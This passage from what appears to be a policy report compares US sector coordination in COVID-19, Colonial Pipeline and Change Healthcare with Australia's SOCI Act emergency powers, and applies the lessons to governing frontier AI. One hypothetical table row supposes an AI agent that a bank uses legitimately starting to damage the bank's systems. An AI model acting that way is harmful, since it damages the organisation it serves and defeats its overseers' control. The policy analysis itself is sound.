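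A broad list of essential workers had made sense in March. If a state wrongly closed a firm that made ventilator parts, patients could die, whereas wrongly leaving a shop open added some infections but did not force another shop to close. Vaccines were different because a dose given to one person was unavailable to another. Planners needed to rank workers, but the list gave a hospital nurse and a cabinet fitter the same status. The CDC's plan therefore gave early priority to only some essential workers, along with vulnerable people.

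CISA left the final choice to the states, and it had no stock of masks or vaccines to distribute. Federal powers to direct supplies came from other laws, such as the Defense Production Act.

### Workers who had to stay

Being on the list let people keep earning, but it could also expose them to the virus. Thompson warned that employers and officials might use the list to make people report for work despite clear risks to their health. According to the review *COVID-19 and Essential Workers*, technology staff could often work from home, while people in essential industries, many of them on lower wages, could not.

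The CDC also relaxed a precaution for critical infrastructure workers that still applied to other people, advising that these workers could keep working after a possible exposure to the virus if they had no symptoms and their employers took extra precautions.

CISA's guidance addressed worker safety. The first version recommended remote work where possible, and staggered shifts and social distancing where it was not. Version 2.0 acknowledged that some essential workers might be unable to work for health reasons. By May, Krebs (2020) was telling employers in *Advisory Memorandum on Identification of Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers During COVID-19 Response* that they "must comply" with applicable federal workplace safety rules. Those rules came from another agency, and CISA could not enforce them.

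This explains why CISA did not require protection, but the workers still went without it. The first version of the list helped keep people at work, but safety became the list's main purpose only in Version 4.0, five months later. States could have attached conditions from the start, and some did fairly early. On 8 April, New Jersey ordered essential shops to limit occupancy to 50% and required workers and customers to wear face coverings.

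### A list of priority users for AI

CISA defined categories of essential work in three days and reached companies in every sector, but it could not order a business to stay open or decide who received a vaccine. In an emergency, a sector structure for AI could probably do similar work by listing the users who should keep access when a developer restricts its model.

If a failure at several data centres left an AI developer with a tenth of its usual computing capacity, it would have to ration access, much as states rationed vaccines. A hospital that relies on the model to check prescriptions might come first, then a bank's fraud team, with advertising agencies near the end. A priority list that covered two in five customers would help little, because there would be capacity for only one in ten.

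If the developer restricts the model because criminals are using it to hack into power stations, each exemption is a possible way around the restriction, just as each open workplace was a possible route for the virus. But the power companies' security staff may need the model to find the flaws before the criminals do. The list of exemptions would have to be limited to particular tasks and verified people, and the developer might also have to monitor what they did. Anthropic made a similar choice when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it made the choice itself and before any emergency had begun.

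A developer would also have to identify which of its accounts serve priority users. Many organisations reach a model through a cloud provider or another company's software, so the developer may not know that an account serves a hospital. Sector councils could help because their members know which services depend on which suppliers. They would need to gather this information in advance and keep it secure, since an attacker could use it to choose whom to impersonate.

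Getting the list adopted should be easier than in 2020. It would need the agreement of a few developers instead of 50 governors, and the developers could apply it through their contracts with customers. But a developer could ignore it, and customers would have strong commercial reasons to lobby for a place on it. CISA could limit the lobbying by publishing each request and its reasons for accepting or refusing it.

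The treatment of essential workers suggests that each entry on the list should also state the conditions for continued use, such as having a pharmacist check every prescription. A hospital that keeps using a model known to be faulty passes some of the risk to its patients, so the developer should restore access only once the hospital can meet those conditions.

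## Where has sector cooperation failed or come too late?

Two ransomware attacks, in which criminals locked a company's files and demanded payment, showed the limits of voluntary cooperation. One stopped the largest fuel pipeline in the United States in May 2021, and the other stopped a medical payments company in February 2024. Both times the attackers got in through a remote connection that the company had protected poorly, and the sector bodies could do little until the damage had spread. CISA has since lost about a third of its staff, and some large companies are building substitutes for the help they used to expect from it.

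### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial's pipeline runs 5,500 miles from refineries on the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor and carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. The company's chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the attack to Congress a month later (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021).

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May, just before 5 a.m. | An employee finds a ransom note on the business network |
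| 7 May, 6:10 a.m. | Staff confirm that they have shut the whole pipeline |
| 7 May, later that morning | Colonial contacts the FBI and arranges a call that includes CISA |
| 11 May | The White House lists its emergency measures; by now CISA and the FBI have published advice for other companies |
| 12 May, evening | Colonial begins to restart its lines |
| 13 May | Deliveries resume to all markets |
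| 27 May | The government announces its first mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines |

The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, had locked business computers. As of 12 May, there was no sign that they had reached the systems that control fuel flow (GAO's *Colonial Pipeline Cyberattack Highlights Need for Better Federal and Private-Sector Preparedness* (2021)). Staff closed the pipeline because they could not tell how far the malicious software had spread. Blount paid the $4.3 million ransom, and the Justice Department later recovered about $2.3 million of it (FCW's *Colonial CEO defends $4.3M ransomware payment* (2021)).

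Drivers began hoarding petrol. At the peak, more than 16,000 filling stations had none to sell, according to *Colonial Pipeline Hack Highlights Growing Energy Security Risks* (Pyziur and Pugliaresi, 2021). The shortage continued after the pumps restarted because fuel moves through the pipeline at three to five miles an hour and takes about two and a half weeks to get from Houston to New York.

### What the agencies and councils did

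Pipelines belong to the transportation sector, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), a part of DHS, oversees their security. But the attack on Colonial threatened energy supplies, so the White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the response. The oil and gas industry's council also belongs to the energy sector.

The national plan for cyberattacks provides for a Unified Coordination Group, which brings the main agencies together in a severe case. Officials did not form one for Colonial because the attack had hit only one company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021). That reasoning makes little sense for a company that carries nearly half of a region's fuel, though it works for one whose competitors can take over its customers. Bennie Thompson, chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, complained at a hearing published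 as *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021) that the government had not even classed the attack as a "significant cyber incident".

CISA did use the councils. Eric Goldstein, who led its cybersecurity work, told the same hearing that it had convened leaders from all 16 sectors under CIPAC to discuss how a long shutdown would affect them. Goldstein (2021) said in *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* that the meeting helped CISA anticipate problems in transport and at chemical plants, and that the agency also held a call for more than 8,000 people from infrastructure companies. He was describing his own agency's work, but both steps were sensible, and a council was well suited to the meeting of sector leaders.

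Agencies got fuel moving by suspending their own rules, not through the meeting or the call. The Environmental Protection Agency let stations in three states and Washington, D.C. sell petrol that did not meet its usual standards, and the Department of Transportation let tanker drivers work longer hours in 18 states and the capital. The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort to Address Colonial Pipeline* (2021) lists these measures and several others but does not mention any sector council or ISAC.

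The warning system was also weak at its first step, getting word of an attack to CISA. CISA heard about this one from the FBI. Days later its acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators that CISA was still waiting for technical details it could share with other companies, which did not surprise him because Colonial was still investigating. He also told them he doubted Colonial would have called CISA at all (Utility Dive). Blount disputed that. "If the FBI had not called [CISA], we would have," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pipeline CEO Defends Company's Cyber Info Sharing* (2021). It is impossible to know whether Colonial would have called, but no rule required it to at the time.

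Before the attack, Colonial received alerts from the oil and gas ISAC and from a Department of Energy programme for sharing threat information, and it belonged to both, according to E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber 'best practices.' It was still hacked*. Signs of the intrusion were visible during the nine days before the attack took effect (Idaho National Laboratory's *DarkSide Ransomware Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (2022)). Blount believed that the attackers had used an old remote-access profile that the company had not meant to keep in use, which an alert about a criminal group's usual methods could not have identified.

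A cybersecurity assessment might have found the account. TSA said it had asked Colonial at least 13 times to take part in physical and cybersecurity assessments. Colonial repeatedly postponed them, citing COVID-19, and did not agree to the cybersecurity assessment until three weeks after the attack.

### Voluntary by choice

Bonnie Watson Coleman, who chaired the hearing, concluded that "voluntary standards have proven insufficient". TSA already had the power to set binding ones. Congress gave it broad authority to issue regulations in 2001 and directed it in 2007 to regulate pipeline security if it thought rules appropriate. TSA chose guidelines instead, arguing that threats emerged much faster than the government could write regulations. Until late 2019 it had six pipeline security staff for an industry of more than 3,000 companies. GAO had reported weaknesses in the programme in 2018,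 and three of its ten recommendations were still open when DarkSide attacked.

The industry still preferred the voluntary approach. Two weeks after the Colonial Pipeline attack, Siciliano (2021), writing for the American Petroleum Institute, argued in *Public-Private Collaboration is Best Cyber Defense for Pipelines* that "prescriptive, bureaucratic rules" could make it harder for companies to adapt, and that actively exchanging threat information was key. The institute is right that detailed technical rules go out of date. However, Colonial already had the kind of information-sharing relationship the institute recommended, and a rule requiring companies to close remote accounts they no longer use would not go out of date quickly.

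A week later, TSA ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks to the government (S&P Global's *Pipeline operators must start reporting cyberattacks to government* (2021)), name a cybersecurity coordinator and check their own practices against the guidelines. The order came 20 days after the attack, and TSA had relied on voluntary cooperation for nearly 20 years before it. TSA was slower to improve its own management. ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* describes a later GAO review in which TSA had fully carried out only one recommendation, to write a workforce plan.

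### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes bills and payments between insurers and the doctors, hospitals and pharmacies they pay. On 21 February 2024 a ransomware attack shut down its systems. The attackers had entered through a remote-access portal without multi-factor authentication and had spent nine days moving through the network and copying data, according to CyberInsider's *Change Healthcare revises breach impact to 192.7 million individuals*. Most of the systems were working again by late April (AAFP's *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024)).

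The Change Healthcare breach exposed data on about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population (Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*). It cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare ups data breach estimate to 190 million people*).

Smaller organisations had less money to fall back on. Clinics that could not send bills did not get paid, and some insurers then rejected their claims for being late. Government Technology reports that some practices ran out of money and had to sell, in some cases to Change's parent company. Hospitals with no direct connection to Change also had trouble, because their partners used it.

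The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the sector's lead agency, had its preparedness office coordinate the response. That office distributed threat intelligence, and HHS talked to insurers and other payment processors about speeding up claims and advance payments (HHS's *Readout of Biden-Harris Administration Convening with Health Care Community Concerning Cyberattack*). About two weeks after the attack, HHS announced relief measures that included urging private insurers in the Medicare programme to advance money to the worst-affected providers and encouraging those in Medicaid to consider doing the same. The head of a hospital association replied that "more must be done" (InsuranceNewsNet's *Feds respond to Change Healthcare cyberattack; hospitals find it lacking*). His members wanted cash, so he had an interest in asking for more. Still, HHS was mostly relying on insurers to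 help voluntarily while clinics had wages to pay.

Greg Garcia, who runs the cybersecurity working group of the health sector's council, testified eight weeks after the Change Healthcare attack. His first recommendation was to map which companies the health system depends on, and this work was "now just getting underway", Garcia (2024) said in *Examining Health Sector Cybersecurity in the Wake of the Change Healthcare Attack*. Officials and companies had been working together on the sector's risks for about two decades without finishing a map that would have shown Change near the centre. Garcia also wanted a rapid response capability shared by government and industry, and a check on cyber risk when health companies merge (Healthcare Innovation's *House Hearing on Cyber Issues Turns to Change Healthcare Attack*), as they had when UnitedHealth bought Change in 2022.

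An ISAC could not have helped much with the main problem, which was that the unpaid clinics needed another way to send their bills. It can warn members about the attackers, but most of those clinics had nothing wrong with their own networks. Banks had prepared for a comparable problem through Sheltered Harbor, which arranges a substitute before a bank loses its records. A hospital that had built its work around one developer's AI model would be in much the same position as the clinics if the model became unavailable.

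### What the auditors keep finding

*Healthcare Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2024) used Change Healthcare as an example and concluded that HHS was still having difficulty as a lead agency. In 2021, GAO had made seven recommendations to improve collaboration within HHS and with the sector. HHS accepted six, and by January 2022 it had carried out one, on sharing information between two of its cybersecurity centres (GAO).

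The same complaints recur in other sectors. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, testified in April 2026 that lead agencies offer companies advice, assessments and training, but most have not worked out how to measure whether companies adopt their recommendations. His clearest example is the communications sector, which CISA leads. In 2021 GAO found that CISA had never assessed whether its programmes for that sector were effective, and five years later the recommendation to do so was still open. The sector's most recent public plan dated from 2015. CISA gave GAO a new one in September 2025, but Montgomery could not find it online.

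Information sharing has had similar trouble. GAO examined it across the sectors and called for improvements, citing the queues at petrol stations after the Colonial attack to show what was at stake (*Improving Communication Could Strengthen Federal Efforts to Prevent Next Major Cyberattack* (2023)).

Montgomery says GAO has made 106 public recommendations since 2010 on federal and critical infrastructure cybersecurity, and that "dozens" remain outstanding. GAO's figures from December 2020 were much larger, with more than 750 of over 3,300 cybersecurity recommendations still open, presumably because they covered all kinds of agency computer systems. Neither total measures danger well, since an agency can close a recommendation by writing a plan without carrying it out.

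### A smaller CISA

Many of these reviews date from before 2025. Since then, CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026). CISA's own assessment, which Montgomery cites, put the vacancy rate in key mission areas at 40%. The president's fiscal 2027 budget proposed cutting up to $707 million more and up to 766 positions, about a quarter of those left.

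There were signs of a reversal that spring, when CISA's acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. Even if CISA filled all of those jobs, they would equal less than half of the posts in the proposed cut.

CISA's staff losses have been heaviest in its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which manages relations with companies and councils. Montgomery cites press reports that the division lost as much as 95% of its staff. One industry source told Axios that companies now found it harder to know whom to give threat information to. CISA was also not among the agencies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

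CISA officials say they can still do their job after the cuts. Montgomery, who wants Congress to strengthen the agency, replied that in 40 years in the navy and government, no subordinate had told him they could work better with half the money and staff. His point is fair, but it assumes that CISA's spending was improving security. Axios reports that some experts doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts, and because CISA seldom measured its results, neither side can show how much the cuts have weakened the country's security.

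### Industry builds its own bodies

In February 2026 nine large companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a non-profit for planning across sectors. The founders were JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AIG, AT&T, Lumen Technologies, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. The alliance grew out of a working group of finance, energy and telecoms executives that had met for more than a decade (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure).

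Its leaders gave two reasons for starting it. The existing councils plan within their own sectors, so a bank's plan may assume that the telephones work and a telephone company's that the electricity does. The government was also withdrawing, having ended CIPAC and cut CISA. Utility Dive describes the alliance's plans for its next 18 months, which include:

- a study of the services that several sectors depend on, such as satellite navigation and undersea cables;
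- a protocol for who makes decisions in a national emergency that hits many sectors at once;
- more operational help to the government against foreign attackers;
- advice to officials on laws and regulation.

The second item would fill a gap in planning. Michele Guido, the alliance's executive director, gave the example of a natural disaster that coincides with a major cyberattack in the same region and said, "That's not how we plan."

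The founders chose one another, though, and none is a hospital, water company or AI developer. They want to keep membership selective and consult smaller organisations without necessarily admitting them. Errol Weiss of the health ISAC warned that a body that duplicated or bypassed the ISACs could confuse the companies they serve. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, welcomed the effort but pointed out that such groups lack the government's intelligence. He added that they also lack the "antitrust immunity" of the old arrangements, although CIPAC never provided any.

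Two more organisations followed that spring. The Center for Cross-Sector Coordination, launched in April, covers all 16 sectors and offers training and an annual event. It connects infrastructure companies with sellers of security products, which may help fund it but gives it a reason to favour those sellers' products (HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026)). In May, eight telecoms companies formed a new ISAC, reasoning that no single company could see every threat (MeriTalk). AT&T and Lumen helped found both this ISAC and the alliance, so some of the same security staff will probably attend more meetings.

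None of the three can waive a fuel standard or inspect a company that refuses an assessment. ANCHOR-CI has since restored a federal framework, but Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, thinks it is too early to say whether it will work better than CIPAC did. He says the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how well they function (CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

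### Four sectors compared

| Sector | Key firms | Regulators' powers at the time | Mutual aid | Crisis record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | More than 3,200 providers, usually one to an area | Mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid | Long-standing contracts for sharing repair crews | Fast recovery from storms; little public evidence on cyberattacks |
| Finance | Many small banks and a few very large ones | Examiners inspect banks and require corrections | Sheltered Harbor's vaults, with no publicly known use in an emergency | Useful warnings; money from a parent company and a bank did more in the ICBC attack |
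| Pipelines | More than 3,000 companies, one with nearly half of the East Coast's fuel | TSA could set rules but relied on guidelines until May 2021 | No oil and gas network comparable to the utilities' | More than five days without the main pipeline, and widespread shortages |
| Health care | Many thousands of providers, heavily dependent on one payments company | Binding rules on patient data; voluntary cybersecurity goals for the sector | Improvised requests for advance payments | About two months of disruption to payments |

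Whether others can do a failed company's work seems to matter more than the number of companies, which explains little because all four sectors have many. Utilities can borrow repair crews, but lorries could not replace a pipeline that carries 100 million gallons a day. The two sectors with the better records also had regulators who routinely checked on companies before a crisis. In 2021 Richard Glick, chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, drew this contrast between electricity and pipelines, and called merely encouraging good practice "an inadequate response" (*Statement from FERC Chairman Richard Glick*).

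By these measures, frontier AI looks more like pipelines or health care than electricity, because very many organisations depend on a few developers.

Four sectors are too few to prove any of this, and some of the evidence is against it. HHS was already enforcing data security rules when Change Healthcare left a portal without a basic safeguard. ICBC's brokerage was in one of the most closely supervised industries in the country, yet it may have left a known flaw unpatched for four weeks. The sectors also faced different hazards. The electricity sector earned its reputation by responding to storms, and a utility hacked by DarkSide might have done no better than Colonial.

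The cases are also famous because of how badly or well they went. Successful information sharing is easy to miss, because if an ISAC's alert led a pipeline company to close an old account in time, there was no shutdown and probably no congressional hearing. And the apparent advantages tend to occur together. Large banks, for example, have both big security budgets and strict examiners.

Pipelines may eventually offer a better test, because TSA added binding rules in 2021 to an industry that already had a council and an ISAC. Fewer successful attacks since then would be some evidence that the rules helped. But after the Colonial Pipeline attack, many companies would probably have spent more on security without an order.

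## What can a government compel when cooperation fails?

In a serious incident, Australia's home affairs minister can authorise orders that make a company hand over information or take a specific step. During a cyberattack, the minister can also send in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to work on the company's computers. American officials have strong emergency powers over the electricity grid and scarce supplies, but no single US law covers every sector in this way. In some emergencies, the Australian powers could apply to an AI model running in a Sydney data centre, but they would have much less effect on the same model running abroad.

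### When the minister can act

The powers are in Part 3A of what Australians call the SOCI Act, and the current text is in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018). Before using any of them, the minister must be satisfied that:

- an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent;
- it has affected, or is likely to affect, the availability, integrity or reliability of a critical infrastructure asset, or the confidentiality of its information;
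- there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security;
- no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

If the government has declared a national emergency that covers the incident, the minister does not have to show the third of these.

Australia has 11 sectors, and the Act defines the critical assets within them. For example, an electricity network counts if it serves at least 100,000 customers, and a hospital counts if it has a general intensive care unit. An American company may have no binding duties as a result of being in a recognised sector, but the owner of a critical asset in Australia can receive an order.

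The secretary, who heads the home affairs department, applies for an authorisation, and the minister must decide personally. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. The minister can issue another after considering how many there have already been. The minister must revoke an authorisation that is no longer needed. In an emergency, the whole process can be oral, but it must be recorded in writing within 48 hours.

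### Three powers

| | Order to give information | Order to act | Intervention by ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Any serious incident | Any serious incident | Cyber incidents only |
| Condition about the company | It probably has information that would help officials decide whether to use their powers | It is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps | Everyone responsible for the asset is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and an order to act would not work |
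| Ministers who must agree | Home affairs | Home affairs; also the privacy minister if the order involves sharing personal information | Home affairs, defence and the prime minister |
| Maximum fine for a company | A$247,500 | A$198,000 | A$247,500 for refusing access or help |

The minister authorises information orders in general terms, and the secretary decides what to ask and whom to ask. A company cannot refuse to answer on the grounds that the answer might incriminate it, but prosecutors and litigants generally cannot use the answer against it in court.

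The minister has much tighter control over orders to act, because the secretary can issue only the exact order the minister approved. The order must be necessary, proportionate and technically feasible, and the minister must consider how it would affect the company's business. The company gets a draft and 24 hours to comment, unless the delay would defeat the order's purpose. An order might require the company to disconnect a network or restore a service, but it cannot require a counterattack.

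In an intervention, staff of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) can analyse a company's computers, install software on them, alter or delete data, and disconnect or remove machines. If the company locks them out, police may use reasonable force against property but not against people. Within three months, ASD's director-general must report to the defence and home affairs ministers on what the agency did and how well it worked.

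The fines in the table, which use April 2026 values from the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026), are trivial for a large AI developer. An individual who disobeys an order to act can also go to prison for up to two years. A developer with an Australian business would probably worry more about losing the goodwill of a government that buys its services than about the fines.

The legal immunity may matter more. A company that follows an order in good faith is not liable for damages, and neither are its staff, its sister companies or the contractors that help it. ASD staff and police are immune from criminal as well as civil proceedings. If three AI developers wanted to suspend a dangerous service at the same time, they would have less need to agree among themselves, since each could obey its own order. In the United States they would need something like a section 708 agreement, negotiated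 in advance.

A company that thinks an order is wrong has few ways to stop it. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) added Part 3A decisions to the list of decisions that Australia's main judicial review statute does not cover. The company could still ask a court to rule on whether the minister had acted lawfully, but under the constitution the court would not decide whether the order was wise. The other checks are the inspector-general of intelligence, who receives a copy of every authorisation, and a parliamentary committee, which receives a report on each incident.

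### From cyberattacks to any serious incident

Parliament created Part 3A in 2021 for cyberattacks alone. An earlier version of the Part on the Federal Register of Legislation is titled "Responding to serious cyber security incidents", the same title as the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's 2022 handbook for companies.

On 9 October 2024, the Australian government introduced a bill to widen its critical infrastructure regime, according to Kara's *Australian Government Introduces Major Amendments to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act*. Officials can now order a company to provide information or take action after a flood, sabotage or an equipment failure. The bill also extended the Act to data storage systems that hold a critical asset's most important business data.

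Only intervention by ASD is still limited to cyber incidents, which the Act defines as accessing, modifying or impairing computers or data without authorisation. The restriction is sensible, since ASD's staff know how to remove an intruder from a network but have no special skill in repairing a flooded substation. It becomes a problem when software does harm while running as its owner intended. If the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 had stopped a critical service, it would be serious enough under the current law for an order to act. But CrowdStrike was authorised to update its customers' computers, so ASD might have had no power to intervene.

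### What the technology industry feared

Technology companies objected strongly to the bill in 2021. Microsoft told the parliamentary committee examining it that a company's own staff know its systems best, and that officials directing the response in the confusion of an attack could make matters worse. Several industry associations argued that such broad powers needed independent oversight and a proper route to judicial review. They also worried that other governments, including less scrupulous ones, would adopt similar powers.

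The Department of Home Affairs (2020) had defended the draft bill in an explanatory document, arguing that infrastructure had become so interconnected that one disruption could spread across the economy. Officials answered the complaint about expertise by saying that the powers were a last resort for companies that could not or would not protect themselves.

In June 2021 Rachel Noble, then ASD's director-general, told the committee about a cyberattack with national consequences that ASD had learned of from the press. The victim's lawyers became involved, the company was slow to share technical information, and after two weeks ASD could still offer only general advice. Three months later the attackers got in again. Noble did not name the company, so outsiders cannot check her account, but it resembles CISA's wait for technical details from Colonial Pipeline in May 2021.

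Microsoft's objection is persuasive for the most complex systems. An intelligence agency could disconnect the servers that run a frontier model, but it could not retrain the model to refuse a dangerous request. The condition that a company be "unwilling or unable" partly meets the objection, because a competent company already doing everything reasonable should not receive an order to act. The industry's request for independent oversight was also reasonable, but Parliament largely rejected it. A fast review by a retired judge, even after the order had taken effect, would have put little burden on the government.

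### Use of the powers and effects on cooperation

It is hard to establish how often ministers have used Part 3A, because even the existence of an authorisation can be "protected information" under the Act, for example if revealing it could harm national security or a company's commercial interests. Unauthorised disclosure is an offence. The parliamentary committee must be told of every order, but a company that received one might not be free to say so. The lack of a well-known case is therefore weak evidence that the powers have never been used.

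The best recent evidence on the Act as a whole is the *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026). Jill Slay, whom the government appointed to conduct the review, drew on 50 written submissions, 89 survey responses and roundtables with more than 600 participants. She found that the Act had made boards more aware of their weaknesses and improved incident reporting, but that it was confusing, duplicated other laws and was poorly enforced. Some companies resented paying to comply while competitors apparently ignored the rules without consequence. Her summary gives no count of Part 3A orders.

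This suggests that compulsory powers have not ended cooperation in Australia. It does not show that the powers improved cooperation, because the same Act also introduced an asset register, risk management programmes and mandatory incident reports, any of which could explain the changes. Slay recommended real enforcement of penalties, but also that officials give companies credit for cooperating voluntarily through the Trusted Information Sharing Network, where Australian companies and officials exchange information about threats.

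Part 3A gives companies mixed incentives. A company can avoid an order to act by taking all reasonable steps itself, which should encourage early cooperation. But a data centre that cuts off a customer at an official's informal request could be sued for breach of contract, and Part 3A would protect it only if it had received an order. Its lawyers might well advise it to wait for an order, and to say that it is "unwilling" to act without one.

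### A harmful model in a Sydney data centre

Suppose an American developer runs its model on rented servers in Sydney. Criminals use the model to break into an Australian bank and disrupt its payments, and the developer refuses to restrict the model.

The incident would probably qualify, because the systems of Australia's major banks are critical infrastructure assets and an interruption to payments could threaten economic stability. A theft from one bank's customers that left payments working might not be serious enough.

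It is less clear whether the data centre is covered. It is a critical asset only if it wholly or primarily serves governments or operators of critical infrastructure, the service relates to their most important business data, and the provider knows this. A data centre with thousands of ordinary customers would fail that test. However, the minister can also authorise orders relating to a "critical infrastructure sector asset", which is any asset that relates to one of the 11 sectors, including data storage and processing. So once the incident has affected the bank, the secretary should be able to give an order to the data centre's owner even though the data centre is not itself critical.

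The developer is probably covered too. Under the Act, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation, an "asset" can be a computer program and an "entity" can be a foreign company. The Act also applies outside Australia. The main doubt is whether selling access to a model counts as a data processing service. The definition requires only a commercial service that processes data on one or more computers, which is broad enough to include model access, but a developer could ask a court to read it more narrowly.

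The minister could then authorise orders requiring the data centre to reveal who rents the servers and the developer to reveal which accounts the criminals use. Other orders could require the developer to block those accounts or suspend the model's ability to write code that attacks other systems. If the developer refused, an order could require the data centre to disconnect the servers. Because the break-in at the bank is clearly a cyber incident, ASD could disconnect the servers itself if neither company would and the prime minister and defence minister agreed.

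The plan would fail if the developer switched its Australian users to servers in Singapore or Oregon, which it could do within minutes. The criminals may also never have used the Sydney servers. An order to block accounts would still bind the developer under Australian law, but officials would need something to enforce it against, such as a local office, local revenue or government contracts. The largest developers have these and would probably comply. A small company abroad might ignore the order. If the criminals had downloaded an open-weight model, there would be no account to block.

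Disconnection could also shut down more than the model. The data centre's operator may not know which machines run the model and may have to disconnect the developer entirely, which would also cut off hospitals that use the developer's other services. The minister would have to weigh that harm in deciding whether the order was proportionate.

Small changes to the facts make a large difference:

| Change to the example | What the minister could do | Main difficulty |
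|---|---|---|
| The model runs only on servers abroad | Order the developer to restrict access | There are no local servers to disconnect |
| The model helps someone to plan a biological attack | Order action if the attack would probably overwhelm hospitals or disrupt another critical asset | ASD cannot intervene, because nobody has interfered with a computer |
| A fault makes the model unavailable, and hospital software that depends on it stops working | Order the developer or the data centre to take feasible steps to restore it | An order is no help if nobody knows how to fix the fault |
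| An AI agent that a bank uses legitimately starts to damage the bank's systems | Order the bank or the developer to disable it | It is unclear whether the damage is "unauthorised", and so whether ASD can intervene |

### Should Australia extend the Act to AI?

*Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure* proposes bringing both data centres and models under the Act. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on policy for large-scale risks, submitted it to Slay's review in December 2025. Its main complaint is that a data centre's coverage under the Act depends on who its customers are. That worked when companies rented storage for their own files, but a general-purpose model serves the whole economy and may be important to a hospital that has no direct contract with the data centre. The data centre may also hold little except the model's weights, the numbers that determine how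 the model behaves, and these may not count as business-critical data.

The charity Good Ancestors gives the example of a 550-megawatt AI campus that OpenAI and the data centre company NEXTDC plan to build in Sydney for A$7 billion. It thinks the Act would probably not cover the campus as a critical asset. The campus's owners would then have no duty under the Act to plan for hazards, report a theft of the model or disclose who controls the site.

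It recommends covering data centres that train or run widely used general-purpose models, whoever their customers are, with a threshold based on the model's size, the computing power used or the consequences of a failure. It also recommends creating a way to cover the models themselves, so that duties fall on developers, who, unlike data centre operators, can test and change a model. The charity wants the government to work out the details with industry and AI safety experts.

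Good Ancestors overstates the gap in emergency powers. It says the government could not order a data centre to act if sabotage there disabled hospital and banking tools, or if a foreign customer used computers rented there to attack Australian banks. But the provision on sector assets appears to allow an order in both cases, because both incidents affect hospitals or banks. The charity is right that there is a gap in prevention, because the duties to plan, report and register apply only to critical assets. An emergency order would also work much better if officials already knew who ran the data centre and what was in it.

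In *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*, Nicholls listed AI services among the critical gaps in the Act's explicit coverage. Slay found wide support for including them in the Act and asked the government to examine the effects of AI.

The government has since proposed to meet part of the first recommendation. The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) proposes replacing the customer-based test with several others, including one for facility size, for which it suggests a starting point of one megawatt of computing equipment. Commercial data centres typically run from about 15 megawatts to well over 100, so most would qualify, and the Sydney campus would be hundreds of times that size. Large cloud providers could also qualify by the scale of their Australian business, even if they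 owned no buildings.

The size test applies to facilities that serve outside customers, and the department would exclude systems that a company uses only for its own purposes. A developer that trained its models in its own facility might argue that it was excluded, although a model stolen or sabotaged there could do as much harm as one stolen or sabotaged in a rented facility.

The department also wants to clarify the definition of a cyber incident so that it includes unauthorised interference by an AI agent and harm from an authorised system that is "compromised, manipulated or materially uncontrolled". This would make clear that ASD could intervene in the bank agent example if the other conditions were met. Ordinary model errors would stay outside the definition, and there would be no separate system for reporting AI incidents. Good Ancestors wants models to be critical infrastructure in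 their own right, but neither measure would do that.

The amendments were still proposals when consultation closed on 31 July 2026. The Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments* describes three public online meetings held that month to explain them.

Other proposals concern Part 3 of the Act, which lets the minister order a company to reduce a security risk before any incident occurs. This power could suit a model that officials believed was dangerous but that had not yet done any damage. At present the minister must first obtain an adverse security assessment of the company, try to negotiate in good faith and normally allow 28 days for comments. The power also covers only critical assets, not sector assets, so the gap that Good Ancestors describes does exist in Part 3.

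The government began consulting on stronger Part 3 powers on 25 March 2026, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Colin Biggers & Paisley report that the maximum fine for a company would rise from A$412,500 to A$3.3 million. Slay had also recommended earlier intervention. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth still described the Part 3 changes as proposals after the second consultation had begun.

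### Two American powers

The closest American equivalent, section 215A of the Federal Power Act, covers only the electric grid. Congress added it in 2015. If the president declares a grid security emergency in writing, the energy secretary can order utilities and other grid companies to take whatever measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the most important parts of the grid. The emergency can be an actual or imminent cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president finds that the emergency continues.

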